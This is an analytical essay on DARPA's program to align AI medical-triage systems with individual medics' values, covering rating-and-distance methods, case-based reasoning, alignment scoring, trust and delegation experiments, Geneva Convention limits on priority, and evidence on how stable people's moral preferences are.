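These models are old, and Hu and colleagues' results are mainly of historical interest. *ALIGN* repeated the test in 2025 with newer models, prompting each for a single answer. Average accuracy ranged from 65.7% to 75.3%, and a model with 70 billion parameters did slightly worse than one with 7 billion. The best result, 82.6%, came from a version of Kaleido, which other researchers had trained to judge whether an action supports or opposes a given value. Kaleido got every protocol-focus question right but only half the fairness questions. Each attribute has so few scenarios that one or two answers can change these figures considerably.

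### Rating each option and choosing by arithmetic

Kitware's later method, few-shot comparative regression, no longer asks the language model to choose. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, describe the steps:

1. For one attribute, the developers give the model a definition and five similar scenarios with their scores.
2. The model writes a short reason and then rates every option on that attribute.
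3. The developers repeat this for each attribute. They can also ask several times and average the ratings.
4. A formula calculates how far each option's ratings are from the target and selects the closest option.

"Few-shot" refers to the handful of examples, and "comparative" to rating all the options together. With two attributes, the formula is the ordinary distance between two points on a graph:

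distance = √((merit rating − merit target)² + (affiliation rating − affiliation target)²)

Suppose the system has to give A or D the last ambulance place. Moreno's merit target is 0.3. The model rates "D first" at 0.9 for merit focus and "A first" at 0.2. These ratings are 0.6 and 0.1 away from the target, so the system sends A.

Another attribute is affiliation focus. Moreno is very loyal to the unit and has a target of 0.9. The model rates "D first" at 0.8 and "A first" at 0.2.

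| Option | Merit rating (target 0.3) | Affiliation rating (target 0.9) | Distance, merit only | Distance, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **D first** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.60 | **0.61** |
| **A first** | 0.2 | 0.2 | **0.10** | 0.71 |

The system now sends D because the developers included a second attribute. Moreno's view of blame and both casualties' injuries are the same as before.

Small errors could change the decision back. If the model rated "D first" at 1.0 for merit focus instead of 0.9, the two options would tie. If Moreno's affiliation target were below about 0.79 instead of 0.9, the system would send A. An error of that size seems quite possible when a dozen probes or fewer determine the target.

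The formula also gives merit and affiliation equal weight, which Moreno never agreed to. If affiliation counted half as much as merit, the distances would be 0.60 for D and 0.50 for A, so A would get the place. Probes that test one attribute at a time can't determine these weights because they don't show what Moreno would do when two values conflict.

Kitware has started to address this. Its systems now predict how relevant each attribute is to a decision, as part of the program's second phase, which began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) presents this as a way to evaluate trade-offs instead of optimizing for one attribute. Predicting relevance should stop personal safety from affecting a choice where the medic is in no danger. In the choice between A and D,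 though, merit and affiliation are both relevant, and the predicted weights could decide who gets the ambulance.

The method lets people inspect the ratings and the arithmetic separately. Developers can also reuse the ratings. To tune the system to Lee instead of Moreno, they only have to change the targets and recalculate the distances.

Adams and colleagues tested the method on two collections of chatbot answers, neither about triage. People had rated one collection for moral values such as care and loyalty, and the other for qualities such as helpfulness and length. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the method chose the answer closest to the target 58.9% of the time on the first collection and 68.4% on the second. Prompting achieved 54.8% and 57.2%. The second collection has two answers per question, so choosing at random would give 50%, and the method still chose the wrong answer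 nearly a third of the time.

The improvement seems to come from the ratings, since adding worked examples to ordinary prompts made little difference. Prompting also became less accurate as the number of attributes grew, and it worked poorly for low targets because the models already tended to choose answers with high ratings. Choosing by distance largely avoided that bias, although it took longer to run.

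Adams and colleagues report that a version of this method raised the average alignment score by 31% over an untuned model on triage scenarios from the program. The score is 1 minus the gap between the target and the average rating of the system's choices. Averages can be misleading, since a system that alternated between choices rated 0 and 1 would perfectly match a target of 0.5.

### Retrieving past decisions

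Case-based reasoning starts from earlier decisions instead of a description of a value. *Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage* describes a system of this kind that Molineaux, Weber and colleagues built in 2024. It searches a library for cases that resemble the new one in both medical details and the decision-maker's profile, then adapts the earlier decision.

For A and D, the library might contain two similar cases, each with an attacker and a soldier who had equal medical claims. In one, a medic with a merit focus of 0.8 sent the soldier, and in the other, a medic with a merit focus of 0.2 sent the attacker. Moreno's target of 0.3 is closer to 0.2, so the system would send A. If the system also matched on affiliation focus, it would need cases from medics who resembled Moreno on both attributes, and there may be few of those.

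The full system also uses probability calculations and repeated simulations to allow for changes in a patient's condition, according to Cohn and colleagues. According to *Algorithmic Decision-Making in Difficult Scenarios*, the designers wanted the system to explain its decisions in terms people can follow. A past case works well as an explanation because the medic can see what an earlier decision-maker did and judge whether the situations are alike.

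A case-based system requires someone to collect the cases. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025) applied a case-based system and prompted language models to people with different attitudes to risk. The case-based system needed a record of earlier choices, while GPT-4 and GPT-5 received only a prompt for each target person. Prompting is therefore easier to set up, but it relies on what the language model has learned about how risk-averse people choose.

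### Scoring the match

To compare a system with a person, Cohn and colleagues calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their two distributions. Suppose *p* is the share of the person's choices in some part of the scale, *q* is the system's share, and *m* is the average of the two. The divergence adds up the following over the whole scale:

divergence = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

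The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Subtracting it from 1 gives a score where 1 is a perfect match.

A simplified example divides the scale in two. Moreno ignored blame on three of the four probes and acted on it once, so the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. Suppose a system does the reverse, with shares of 0.25 and 0.75. The average share is 0.5 in both halves of the scale. Each of the two sums is 0.75 × log₂(1.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.5), or 0.19, so the divergence is 0.19 and the score is 0.81.

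| System | Acts on blame | Score | Agrees with Moreno on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same spread, but a different exception | 1 probe of 4 | 1.00 | 2 probes of 4 |
| Never acts on blame | 0 probes of 4 | 0.86 | 3 probes of 4 |
| Does the opposite of Moreno every time | 3 probes of 4 | 0.81 | 0 probes of 4 |

The system with a perfect score disagrees with Moreno on half the probes. The system that always does the opposite still scores 0.81. The program's smooth curves contain more detail than two halves of a scale, but they also don't record which answer belonged to which probe. A system with a high score therefore has roughly the same mixture of tendencies as Moreno, but it may not make Moreno's choice for A and D.

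A system also has to vary its choices to match a person whose choices vary. It could draw a new merit target from Moreno's distribution for each decision. With merit focus alone, it would then send A about three times in four and D otherwise. This could raise the score, but who gets the last ambulance place would depend partly on a random draw, which is odd if Moreno had a reason for the exception.

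### The latest alignment results

McVay and colleagues report that tuned systems matched their targets significantly better than untuned ones on all four current attributes. Tuned systems also did better on several pairs of attributes, including affiliation focus with merit focus, and on targets that combined all four attributes as measured in real participants. The results held across language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek. The gap between tuned and untuned systems was larger than the variation in people's attribute scores.

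This is good evidence that developers can steer these systems, and the four-attribute targets are a much harder test than the single high or low values used in 2024. However, a "significant" difference can still be small, and an untuned system is a weak baseline because it has no information about the target. This evidence also doesn't show whether people notice the better match and trust the system more.

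The participants also limit what the results show. McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from two military units, 52 of them combat medics, and analysed data from 64 of the 75. The participants were not the senior surgeons DARPA originally had in mind as models for an aligned system.

None of these alignment scores measures medical accuracy. In another example from Adams and colleagues, a bomber is bleeding massively from an abdominal wound, and a victim is bleeding moderately from an arm. The untuned system treats the bomber first. A system tuned to put great weight on blame treats the victim first and gets a better alignment score, even if the bomber dies while waiting.

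In a separate Kitware test of tagging, *Aligning a Large Language Model Protocol-Based Medical Triage Decision Making*, Veenhuis, Bray and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 casualties and compared a language model's tags with those required by START, SALT and a British military protocol. Without a protocol in its prompt, the model matched none of them well and tended to underestimate how urgent casualties were. Its tags matched better when the prompt included the protocol, and better still when it also included worked examples, with the best results for START. When given examples for SALT, the model more often tagged yellow casualties red. This study, too, measured how well the model followed a protocol rather than whether its tags were medically accurate.

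*Role-Based Ethics for Decision-Maker Alignment* (Rauch, Molineaux and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking an aligned system's decisions against the US military's casualty-care guidelines, and allowing departures that similar past decisions justify. This check might stop a system from treating the bomber's abdominal wound last, unless the library included a case in which a medic had done the same for reasons the developers had accepted.

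## Whether people trust and delegate to an aligned system

In the program's latest triage results, military medical personnel chose an aligned system over an untuned one 85% of the time. But how closely a system matched them explained only about 5% of the variation in their trust in it. An earlier experiment found no significant link between alignment and trust.

### How the experiments work

Most of the experiments resemble a design in DARPA's *In the Moment*, the 2022 call for proposals:

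1. Researchers measure each participant's value attributes with probes.
2. Researchers pick a system whose attributes are close to the participant's (aligned) and one whose attributes are far away (misaligned). Another system has no attribute target (baseline).
3. Participants read each decision-maker's triage decisions without knowing who or what made them.
4. Participants rate how much they trust each decision-maker, and choose which one they would let make similar decisions.

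The same system can be aligned for one participant and misaligned for another. For example, a system that ignores blame would be aligned for Moreno, who usually ignores it too, but misaligned for a medic who thinks attackers should be treated last.

Hiding the source keeps people's general attitudes to AI out of the results. Cohn and colleagues argue that, because everyone also sees the same scenarios, any variation in trust could be attributed to alignment. That claim is too strong, because if most participants think like Moreno, the system that ignores blame will be the aligned one for most of them, and they may trust it for another reason, such as sounder medical choices. The argument would be more convincing if participants with opposite values each trusted the system that matched their own.

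DARPA's call set preliminary goals for these tests. Triage professionals should prefer the aligned system to the baseline 60% of the time in the program's first phase and 85% in its second (one passage gives 80%). The alignment score should also track people's trust ratings, with an intraclass correlation of 0.3 at first and 0.5 later. This statistic is 1 when two sets of scores agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

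### The dry run

Cohn and colleagues call their first structured test of alignment and trust a dry run. The 32 participants included military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and civilian paramedics. They worked through scenarios in text and virtual reality, then rated systems tuned to 14 to 16 targets. The targets covered two attributes, value of life (saving the most people) and quality of life (favouring patients likely to function well afterwards). Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute.

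The researchers blamed the shortage of probes, the unclear scenarios, and insufficient training of the systems. These explanations are plausible, but researchers can usually find similar ones after a disappointing result.

The study was also small. If each of the 32 people had given only one rating, a correlation would have had to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant. Each gave several, which helps somewhat, but the study could still easily have missed a weak link, so it is mainly evidence against a strong one.

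### The next study

For the next study, Cohn and colleagues cut each scenario to six probes and added the estimates of injury severity. They also showed participants the options each decision-maker had rejected, and tried a new way of estimating a person's distribution from a few answers.

This time, alignment on value of life predicted both trust and willingness to delegate. Results for quality of life remained weak or inconsistent. Because the researchers had changed several things at once, it is hard to tell which change led to the different result.

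Participants' views of the system's competence could also partly explain the result for value of life. A system with a low value-of-life target gives scarce resources to the most critical casualty even if fewer people survive overall. Many participants would probably consider that bad triage, and so distrust the system's medical judgment as much as its values. Quality of life is more contested, so it is a better test of the program's idea, and the results for it supported the idea less.

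### Recalculating the scores

Cohn and colleagues then recalculated the alignment scores from the same study, using their probability-based method instead of experts' fixed scores. With the new scores, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes.

This is weaker evidence than an analysis chosen in advance would provide. The researchers developed the new method partly because quality of life had performed poorly. If the new method had also failed, they could have tried another, and they would probably have emphasized whichever one worked.

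Running several analyses makes a false positive more likely. A test at the usual 5% level has a one-in-twenty chance of finding a link where none exists. Two attributes and two outcomes (trust and delegation) make four tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Scoring everything a second way adds more tests. Because the tests share data, the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

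The new scores may still be better, because noise in a measure weakens observed correlations. If noise made up half the variation in the alignment score, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.21, and removing the noise would legitimately strengthen the result.

Researchers could tell luck from better measurement only by fixing the new method in advance and applying it to new participants. The program's later US study could not distinguish the two for quality of life because the program was testing different attributes by then.

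### A strong preference and a weak correlation

McVay and colleagues tested those newer attributes, including merit focus and affiliation focus, on 64 military medical personnel recruited from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. The table gives the main results.

| What they tested | Result | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and trust, one attribute at a time | r = .22 | 189 ratings by 63 people |
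| Alignment and trust, several attributes together | r = .23 | 256 ratings by 64 people |
| Choice between aligned and baseline | Aligned system chosen 85% of the time | 256 observations |

All three relationships with alignment were statistically significant. People gave higher trust ratings to better-matched systems, and alignment predicted which system they chose. The 85% figure equals Kitware's goal for the second phase.

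The trust correlations are much less impressive. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that one measure accounts for in the other, so at r = .22, alignment accounted for about 5% of the variance in trust. The rest came from other factors, including how trusting each participant was, how they used the rating scale, and what they thought of particular decisions. DARPA's call describes correlations of 0.25 to 0.4 as medium for measures of trust. An intraclass correlation is normally no higher than an ordinary one for the same data, so these results would probably miss even the first phase's preliminary goal of 0.3.

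The same people's answers can show both a strong preference and a weak correlation. For example, seven medics might each rate two systems from 1 to 10 and then choose the one they rated higher.

| Medic | Trust in baseline | Trust in aligned | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | Aligned |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | Aligned |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | Aligned |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | Aligned |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | Aligned |
| 6 | 7 | 9 | Aligned |
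| 7 | 9 | 8 | Baseline |

Six of the seven medics (86%) choose the aligned system. Yet the correlation between alignment and trust across the 14 ratings is only .22, because it includes differences in trust between medics, which are much larger than the difference between the two systems. Medic 7, for example, trusts even the baseline more than most of the others trust the aligned system. In a forced choice, each medic compares the two systems by their own standard, so a small but consistent advantage is enough for most of them to choose the aligned system.

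Someone choosing one of these systems for a particular medic would do well to pick the aligned one, but the alignment score would not help much in predicting how much that medic trusts it. For example, Medic 1 picks the aligned system but rates their trust in it at 3 out of 10.

It also isn't very surprising that people prefer a system chosen for its similarity to them over an untuned one. A harder test would compare the aligned system with one that has different values but makes better medical decisions.

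### A pilot with untrained civilians

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a simpler experiment from the same program. The 263 participants had no medical training; 218 were recruited through Reddit and 45 through Amazon's MTurk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Participants made a choice in each of four triage scenarios. They then saw a decision-maker make the same or the opposite choice in a similar scenario, and rated their trust in that decision-maker on a five-point scale.

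The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the decision-maker agreed with the participant. For example, if 40% of people would rate an opposing decision-maker above neutral, about 55% would do so for one who agreed with them. The correlation between alignment and trust was .22 in the MTurk group and .15 in the Reddit group, similar to the results from military personnel.

This is useful support from a larger sample, but "alignment" here means agreement on one choice, not similarity of values. Someone who treats a child first because the child has more years to live could count as aligned with a decision-maker who does so because the child's injury is easier to fix.

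The pilot also tested whether explanations help by showing some participants an explanation of each decision, letting others open one with a button, and giving the rest none. In the regression, having no explanation, compared with having one behind a button, cut the odds of a higher rating by about 36% when the decision-maker disagreed with the participant and about 10% when it agreed, but the explanation effects were not statistically significant. These results do not support the paper's abstract, which reports the opposite pattern, that explanations had the greatest effect when people already agreed with the AI.

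### The journal article and the UK trial

*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, published online in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* on 28 October 2025, has the program's main claim as its title. Like the program's other work, it concerns medical triage decisions on which experts disagree. It counts as independent support only to the extent that its participants differ from those in the studies above.

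British medics took part in a trial the same month, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, researchers measured each participant's attributes in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. An AI then imitated a lead medic whose attributes either matched the participant's or did not. Participants reviewed the medic's decisions and said whether they trusted the medic enough to delegate, learning only afterwards that it was an AI.

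Dstl's account of the trial, dated 26 March 2026, gives no results. UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reported that analysis was continuing, and no results seem to have appeared since. The earlier finding still needs to be tested on new participants. This trial could do that because it included quality of life, provided the researchers score that attribute by the recalculated method.

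### When people can keep the decision

A forced choice between two systems cannot show that someone would delegate to either. A medic who wanted to make every triage decision personally would still have to choose one, and that choice would count towards the 85%.

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 participants from the United States and Britain completed a questionnaire about their values and then read advice from three chatbots on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for family. One chatbot recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, for reasons the participant shared. Another recommended the same option for reasons based on the competing value. The third gave reasons the participant shared but recommended the opposite option.

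Participants then chose which chatbot, if any, to use for new tasks. They chose none 12% of the time when they would only consult the chatbot. This rose to 38% when the chatbot would act on their behalf, even though one of the three matched their values in both its decisions and its reasons.

These were ordinary people with everyday problems, and a medic with thirty casualties may be much keener to hand over some decisions. Still, the result suggests the 85% would be lower if "none" were an option, especially since DARPA wants systems that act without a human checking each decision.

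In the same experiment, participants choosing whom to ask for advice most often picked the chatbot that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision (40% of choices). Participants in the studies by Cohn and colleagues saw decisions without explanations. Suppose a medic would give D the last ambulance place out of loyalty to the unit, and a system gives D the place because A attacked people. From the decision alone, the medic would see a perfect match, but might think differently after reading the system's reason.

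Real users would also know they were dealing with a machine. Smith and colleagues cite two studies with conflicting results. Bigman and Gray (2018) found that people prefer humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, while Candrian and Scherer (2022) found people more willing to delegate to an AI than to a person. Hiding the AI was a sensible way to isolate the effect of alignment, but it leaves open how many medics would delegate to a system they knew was an AI.

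### Being trusted and deserving trust

Turek described the alignment score as a way to establish "appropriate trust". The experiments measure how much people trust a system, not whether that trust is appropriate. A medic can trust a system that makes bad decisions or distrust one that makes good ones. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes calibrating trust as judging whether the delegate deserves the delegation.

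What a system must do to deserve trust depends on the decision. When two casualties have equal medical claims, a medic may reasonably ask only that the system share the medic's values, but when the question is who will die without surgery, the system's predictions must also be accurate.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* treats delegation as a trade-off between how well the delegate's values match, how accurate its beliefs are, and what actions it can take. Its argument implies that a delegate whose values match less well can sometimes be the better choice. Suppose Moreno has to delegate 50 equally important decisions, of which 40 depend on spotting a severe injury and 10 depend on how much blame matters.

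| System | Injury decisions right | Blame decisions as Moreno would want | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Moreno's values, weaker diagnosis | 24 of 40 | 10 of 10 | 34 of 50 |
| Differs on blame, stronger diagnosis | 36 of 40 | 5 of 10 | 41 of 50 |

By Moreno's own standards, the system that differs on blame is the better choice. But Moreno might not realize this from reading the decisions, because the person a system imitates may be the least able to spot its errors. Moreno would trust a system more if it overlooked the same injuries Moreno did, since its decisions would seem right.

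*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) directly compared trust with accuracy. Physicians ranked AI models by how much they would rely on them in each case, and the researchers checked the models' answers against the correct ones. For the model that worked as an agent, they counted 49 cases of over-reliance, in which physicians ranked it first although its answer was wrong, and only 5 in which physicians ranked it lower although its answer was right. It is not clear that more trust would have helped these physicians.

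*Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that an AI aligned with human goals will often need to estimate people's tendency to trust it too much and counter it where necessary. Developers have no reason to build this in if a program scores their systems by how often people choose them. In *Challenges and Choices when Evaluating Alignment in Human-AI Systems*, McVay and de Visser (2025) include in the evaluation both whether aligned systems are better and whether people trust them more, but the published trust results cover only the second question.

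Participants in the studies by Cohn and colleagues also had only the decisions to judge by. In the model of trust in DARPA's call, people take a risk, see the outcome and adjust their trust. These experiments involved no real patients, and participants had no outcomes to learn from. Smith and colleagues recommend drills under time pressure and longer studies of how trust changes after an AI makes a mistake. If medics kept trusting an aligned system after it had misjudged several casualties, alignment would be reducing safety.

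The program's move into cyber defence may make such tests easier. Kitware describes choices between confidentiality, integrity and availability, such as whether to shut down an infected hospital server to protect patient records or keep it running so doctors can read them. Its researchers are testing autonomous agents in simulated networks, where they could check whether an attack succeeded and compare the result with people's trust in the agent. DARPA also wants a theory that predicts delegation across domains, but so far the published evidence on trust comes only from triage.

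## Whether expert disagreement justifies copying one person's values

Medics may prefer to delegate to a system that shares their values, but that doesn't show that such a system should decide who gets the last ambulance place. The case for letting it do so has four steps:

1. Trusted experts disagree about some triage decisions.
2. Where they disagree, no answer is right.
3. So the way to judge a system is by how closely it matches a trusted person.
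4. Whoever delegates the decision may choose whose values the system follows.

The first three steps follow DARPA's 2022 call for proposals. DARPA never states the last step as a principle, but its example of a system tuned to a hospital commander depends on it.

### Disagreement and right answers

Clinicians disagree, but often because of error or unequal skill, in which case at least one of them is wrong. To show that a decision has no right answer, researchers would at least have to show that clinicians still disagree when they accept the same medical facts.

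The program's researchers now use different wording. McVay and colleagues describe difficult decisions as ones with "multiple right answers", which is easier to defend and changes the case for copying a trusted surgeon. If no answer is right, the surgeon's isn't either, and it is hard to see why a system should copy it instead of tossing a coin. Copying the surgeon is a reasonable way to choose among several right answers, provided the surgeon's answer is one of them. Somebody has to check that separately, because a high alignment score doesn't show whether the surgeon's answer is right.

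Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. They add that developers may impose further restrictions, such as safety rules.

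Triage needs such restrictions. Many soldiers might agree that their own wounded should be treated first, so a test based on how many people agree would count that answer as reasonable, even though it would be illegal in a war between states.

### What the Geneva Convention and medical ethics exclude

The *Geneva Convention (I) on Wounded and Sick in Armed Forces* (1949) sets out how armies must treat wounded soldiers, including the enemy's. Article 12 requires care without adverse distinction based on sex, race, nationality, religion, political opinions or similar criteria, and states that "Only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment".

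Suppose casualty A, the suspected attacker at the military base, is an enemy soldier in a war between two states. Article 12 protects A and D equally. Neither A's part in the attack nor D's membership of the medic's unit is a medical reason to treat D first, so the Convention doesn't authorize a system to do so on either ground.

Article 12 allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, and it makes no exception for using blame or loyalty to break a tie. Strictly speaking, a coin toss isn't an urgent medical reason either, but someone has to go first, and a coin toss at least doesn't distinguish between A and D. An ambulance place isn't quite the same as treatment, but it would be odd to allocate places by loyalty when surgeons may not use it to choose whom to treat first.

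Affiliation focus conflicts with the rule even when no enemy is involved. The International Committee of the Red Cross summarizes the law as allowing priority for medical reasons but not for nationality. A medic who favours their own unit over another in the same army isn't discriminating by nationality, but unit membership still isn't a medical reason.

Article 13 of the Convention restricts this protection to armed forces, certain militias and resistance movements, and some people who accompany or support them. If A were a civilian who attacked the base in peacetime, Article 12 would not apply. In a civil war, Article 3 would require care for the wounded and humane treatment without adverse distinction, but it has no sentence about priority.

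Medical ethics covers much of what the Convention leaves out, at least for doctors. In its statement on armed conflict and "other situations of violence", the WMA permits no distinction between patients "except based upon clinical facts". The WMA first adopted this statement in 1956 and last revised it in October 2023, at the same assembly where it withdrew its disaster statement. The rule for violent situations is still strict, because the withdrawn statement excluded wars and the looser "principally" wording applies to public health emergencies.

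The thief in *ALIGN* is harder to classify. A car hit both the thief and the person who tried to stop the theft, and Article 12 plainly doesn't cover either of them. If the scene counts as a situation of violence, the untuned model follows the WMA's rule by first treating the thief, who has worse injuries, while the model tuned to high moral desert breaks that rule.

The prompt behind the tuned choice is broader than the example suggests, because it allows the model to withhold resources from people hurt during "nefarious activities" or through personal neglect, which could include a soldier who forgot a helmet. The prompt for low moral desert lets the model go by medical urgency instead. Only the low setting is compatible with the WMA's rule, so the two are not equally acceptable ways to triage.

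The same problem affects *ALIGN*'s fairness attribute. A high score means valuing nobody more because of their group, identity or past actions, which is close to what Article 12 requires. But the software makes this legal duty a matter of preference by also offering a low score as a target, which can mean favouring friends, members of one's own group or people of high status.

The program's four current attributes fare differently under these rules.

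| Attribute | Relevant rule | Room for a medic's own values |
|---|---|---|
| Merit focus | Blame is neither an urgent medical reason nor a clinical fact | None |
| Affiliation focus | Unit membership is neither of these | None |
| Personal safety | The WMA tells doctors not to abandon the wounded, but lets them consider their own safety | Some |
| Search or stay | Article 15 of the Convention requires armies both to search for the wounded and to ensure their care, and ranks neither duty above the other | A good deal |

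Two attributes that the program has dropped, value of life and quality of life, would also leave some room. The WMA's withdrawn disaster statement told doctors to save the greatest number of lives and to keep lasting harm to a minimum. Those aims can conflict, and the statement gave no rate for trading one against the other. (Favouring patients who will function well afterwards has its own difficulty, since it can count against people who were already disabled.)

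### Measuring an attribute without endorsing it

Defenders of the program can reply that measuring merit focus doesn't mean endorsing it. A commander might want to know which medics are inclined to punish attackers, in order to keep that inclination out of the system. DARPA also planned for limits in its original call, which set aside a separate contract for law, ethics and policy and asked for a draft model for certifying these systems.

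This is a good reply, and Sorensen and colleagues similarly recommend systems that people can steer to many attributes within an acceptable range. They admit that choosing the range can be subjective or arbitrary, but in wartime triage Article 12 already determines part of it.

The limits would have to be dependable, though, and a prompt alone is not. On the moral-desert questions in *ALIGN*, prompted models chose the intended answer between 67% and 83% of the time, averaged over high and low targets. An instruction to ignore blame would be a poor way to comply with the Convention if it failed in one of every six cases.

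Limiting the attributes would also weaken the evidence on trust. Merit focus and affiliation focus were among the attributes behind the 85% preference for aligned systems, and McVay and colleagues do not break the figure down by attribute. Some participants may have preferred the aligned system because it favoured their own side. Nobody has shown that the preference would be as strong for a system limited to the permitted attributes.

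### Whether people have stable values to copy

Judging a system by how well it matches a person's answers assumes that the person would give roughly the same answers next week. Two studies tested this with a choice much like the one between A and D, in which participants had to decide which of two patients would get the only available kidney.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between two patients 60 times in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the layout changed to make them harder to recognize. The analysis covers 19 people in one study and 52 in another. In the larger study, the patients differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, ability to work and obesity.

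When nearly everyone agreed on who should get the kidney, individuals gave something other than their usual answer less than 1% of the time. For the three contested pairs in the larger study, they did so 12% to 14% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues give a range of about 10% to 18% across both studies. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

A rate of 14% is far from random, since someone who answered a question 20 times by tossing a coin would give their less common answer about 41% of the time on average. But the inconsistency matters more than it may seem if developers ask each question only once. A medic who gives their less common answer 14% of the time will contradict a single earlier answer about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86), because either answer could be the less common one.

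Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the larger study, people took a median of 8 seconds over answers that departed from their usual choice, compared with 6 seconds over the others. They were also less consistent when their other answers implied that they valued the two patients almost equally.

Boerstler and colleagues then trained a separate model on each session and checked how often pairs of models made the same prediction. For comparison, they trained models on different people and on an imaginary participant who always followed a fixed rule.

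| Models compared | Agreement, smaller study | Agreement, larger study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Fixed rule, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |

Two models of the same person agreed only about six percentage points more often than models of two strangers. This gap probably understates how much people agree with themselves, so it is weaker evidence against copying one person's values than it seems. The models of different people learned from all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person learned from only one session each and so were noisier. Even for the fixed rule, agreement reached only about 88%.

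In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. The patients now differed in up to eight ways, including past violent crimes and drinking. Participants changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time on average, and did so more often when the considerations were evenly balanced.

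That instability made people harder to imitate. Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on two measures, how consistent their answers were and how consistent the models fitted to each session were. Models trained on individuals had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people in the less consistent half on both measures than for people in the more consistent half on both. For the least consistent group, the models also usually became less accurate as people answered more questions after training.

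These studies don't settle the question for medics, because the participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices. In the later study, only 404 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed enough sessions. Professionals treating real patients might be more consistent, or they might be less consistent under fire. The medical trainees in Ghana were not fully consistent even on written cases.

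### How much instability matters

The kidney studies also contain evidence in the program's favour. For one contested pair, answers split 53% to 47% across all participants, but individuals gave their usual answer 86% of the time. Most of the split must therefore come from stable differences between people, which supports the claim that disagreement can be more than noise.

Those differences also help with prediction. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), another study of kidney choices, found that models of individuals outperformed models of groups. Keswani and colleagues found that a language model trained on everyone's answers together was less accurate than models trained on each person's answers separately.

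A defender could add that a system with a fixed target might be more consistent than Moreno, the medic it copies, whose judgment may vary with fatigue. That consistency is an advantage only if the developers recorded Moreno's considered view and not a passing mood.

Repeating the questions would help to tell these apart, but each person would have to give more answers. Boerstler and colleagues asked each person for 600 answers, while DARPA wanted no more than hundreds of questions across all the scenarios in a domain and excluded methods that need large numbers of human interactions.

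Repeating a question also can't show which answer to follow. Many of the steadier participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. If they were working out what mattered to them, a system should copy their later answers, but if they were getting tired, it should copy their earlier ones. Their choices alone don't show which happened, so Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons.

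Some people may be indifferent between two patients and answer differently each time without having changed their minds. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the choice still matters to the patients. If Moreno has no preference between A and D, a system aligned with Moreno's one recorded answer turns an arbitrary choice into a policy. Letting Moreno answer "no preference" would be more faithful, but a forced choice doesn't allow that.

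The standard also affects which system looks best. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kohane, 2024) used the choices of one physician, Kohane, as the correct answers because clinicians share no universal standard for such decisions. For each of 200 pairs of simulated patients, Kohane decided which patient a doctor should see first, then gave three language models 100 further decisions as examples. The examples raised GPT-4o's agreement with Kohane from a kappa of 0.17 to 0.26, but lowered Gemini Advanced's from 0.23 to 0.14 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.17 to 0.05.

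In a related test, Kohane made one change to the standard, giving priority to every patient with eye pain, and the models' rankings shifted considerably. Those models are long out of date, and newer ones may follow examples much better. But a ranking based on one person's answers can still change when those answers change, which makes it a weak basis for choosing a system.

### Whose values should count

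DARPA links the choice of values to responsibility. The senior surgeon in its example would probably be held responsible for the system's decisions. This explains why the surgeon would want the system's values to match their own, but it doesn't show that the surgeon is entitled to that. Judges are also responsible for their sentences, but few people would conclude that they may sentence according to their personal values.

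Ordinary medicine mostly goes by the patient's values. Kohane describes the usual practice as finding out informally what the patient prefers and aiming for the outcomes that matter most to them. The patient has to live with the result. At the military base, the medic sets the system, but A and D are the ones who have to live with the result.

McVay and colleagues mention another possible use, a patient advocate that brings someone's lifestyle and treatment priorities into medical decisions. Letting the user choose the values would be much easier to justify for that use, because the user would also bear the consequences.

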